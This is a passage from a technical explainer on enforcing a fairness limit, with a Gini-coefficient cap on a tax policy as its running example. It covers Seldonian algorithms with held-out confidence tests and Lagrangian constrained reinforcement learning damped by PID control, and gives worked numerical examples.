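A Seldonian algorithm builds this final test into the learning method. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Philip Thomas and colleagues published the main account in 2019, after a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). The designer writes the constraint as a quantity $g$ that must not be positive, which for the Gini rule is the true value minus 0.40. The designer also chooses $\delta$, the highest acceptable chance of breaking the constraint. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ must satisfy

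$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to search for a candidate that performs well and seems likely to meet the constraint, and the second to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer needs a fallback, such as keeping the present tax.

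Keeping the two parts separate removes the selection problem. The search may try a thousand candidates on the first part, but only one reaches the second, and luck in the search has no effect on the new data. With a standard error of 0.01 and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the final estimate must be below 0.3835 to pass. A candidate with a true value of 0.41 passes 0.4 percent of the time, and one with a true value of 0.37 passes 91 percent.

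If the amount of data is fixed, splitting it makes the final test less precise. With half the data in each part, the standard error of the final test rises to 0.014 and the cutoff falls to 0.377, so a candidate with a true value of 0.37 passes 68 percent of the time. If the agent instead used all the data for both steps and applied the strict cutoff for 100 candidates, that candidate would pass only 39 percent of the time, although the search would have more data with which to find it.

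The search can still waste effort on candidates that later fail the final test. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which applies the method to the later effects of decisions on people, explains that comparing many candidates on the same data makes the search overconfident, so it widens the confidence interval during the search. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) doubles the interval's width for the same reason. In the running example, a doubled interval would require an estimate below 0.367 during the search, which happens to match the strict cutoff for 100 candidates. Widening the interval only raises the chance of finding a candidate that passes. The guarantee comes from the final test, so it holds however the search works.

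However, it holds only if the final test happens once. If a designer gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the search and tries again on the same held-out data, those data become part of the search. If 20 candidates are all just above the limit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the algorithm calculates the bound. The examples above assume normal errors. A bound that doesn't need this assumption can use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent runs and known limits on the result. Since the Gini is always between 0 and 1, the margin for $n$ runs is

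$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.0165 at $\delta = 0.05$ takes about 5,500 runs, or about 220 if the designer knows that the Gini always stays between 0.3 and 0.5. If the Gini varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the normal approximation gives the same margin with nine runs, but it is unreliable with so few. Many simulators can produce thousands of runs, but a government with one reading a year could never collect that many.

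Later work has extended the method to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same three steps (splitting the data, choosing a candidate and testing it) to train a model on human preferences. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also aims to let users state the risk they will accept. It points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate one that someone else's algorithm has already trained. This limitation matters for governments, which are more likely to buy a trained system than to build one.

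An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee, so a designer also needs to know how often the algorithm finds a usable policy. The guarantee also covers only conditions like those in the held-out data. If real high earners avoid a tax in ways that the simulated ones do not, a policy can pass the test and still break the limit.

### Penalties that swing around the limit

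Constrained reinforcement learning deals with the limit during training instead of at the end. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn more reward, and the constrained version subtracts a penalty when the policy exceeds the limit. The size of the penalty depends on a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the price of each unit of excess. For the Gini rule, the agent maximises

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(G - 0.40)$$

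After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{G} - 0.40)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment. The price rises while the estimate is above 0.40 and falls while it is below, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

This method tends to overshoot. The penalty weight on inequality keeps rising while the Gini is above 0.40, so it peaks just as the Gini reaches the limit. The agent therefore reduces inequality more than necessary and does worse on its other goals. The weight then falls too low, and the Gini rises above the limit again.

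A simplified model shows the cycle. Let $\lambda^*$ be the price at which the policy stays the same, and suppose the Gini changes after each round in proportion to the difference from that price:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t - a\,(\lambda_t - \lambda^*), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(G_{t+1} - 0.40)$$

With $a\eta = 0.1$, if the Gini starts at 0.42 when the price is $\lambda^*$, it falls to 0.38 and returns to 0.42 about every 20 rounds, indefinitely. The model has no noise, so the swings come from feedback, as with the tax that switched itself off. But the price can take any value, so damping suits it better than a gap between on and off values.

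In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed to damp the swings with PID control, a standard method in engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With $\Delta_t = \hat{G}_t - 0.40$, the price becomes

$$\lambda_t = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_t + K_I\,I_t + K_D\,D_t\big)$$

Here $I_t$ is the running total of past excesses, which the ordinary method already uses, and $D_t$ is the latest increase in the Gini, or zero if it fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the weight of each term. The proportional term is proportional to the present excess, so it shrinks as the Gini falls, and the penalty can start to fall before the Gini is back down to the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty while the Gini is rising, even before it passes the limit.

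Adding only a proportional term to the simplified model, with $aK_P = 0.2$, stops the cycle. The Gini falls from 0.42 to 0.392, rises to 0.4025 and soon settles at 0.40. Each swing is about a third as large as the one before.

The derivative term is more sensitive to noise. If two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.014, so the price would react to many increases that never happened. Averaging the estimates first reduces the noise but delays the response, which can bring back some of the overshoot.

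The water-truck algorithm uses a different kind of multiplier, which rises slightly after each run for every time equity fell below 0.7. A count of violations can't be negative, so the multiplier never falls merely because the policy avoids violations. Instead, the algorithm caps it at the average reward divided by the share of steps with a violation. With an average reward of 0.8 and violations in 5 percent of steps, the cap is 16, and at that level the penalties cancel out a typical run's reward. This avoids the usual cycle, but an unlucky series of runs can leave the multiplier too high. The tax game of 2026 has no multiplier for its inequality limits and ends the run when one is broken.

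Damping does not correct errors in the estimate. The algorithm steers the estimated Gini towards 0.40, so if the estimate is 0.013 too low, as with the missing millionaire, the true value settles at 0.413. The designer can leave a guard band by setting the training limit below 0.40.

The final policy also depends on when training stops. In the undamped cycle, the Gini is above 0.40 about half the time. Saving a policy after every round and keeping the one with the lowest estimated Gini again means choosing among noisy estimates. It is safer to train with a damped multiplier, choose one policy, and test it once on runs that weren't used to train or choose it.
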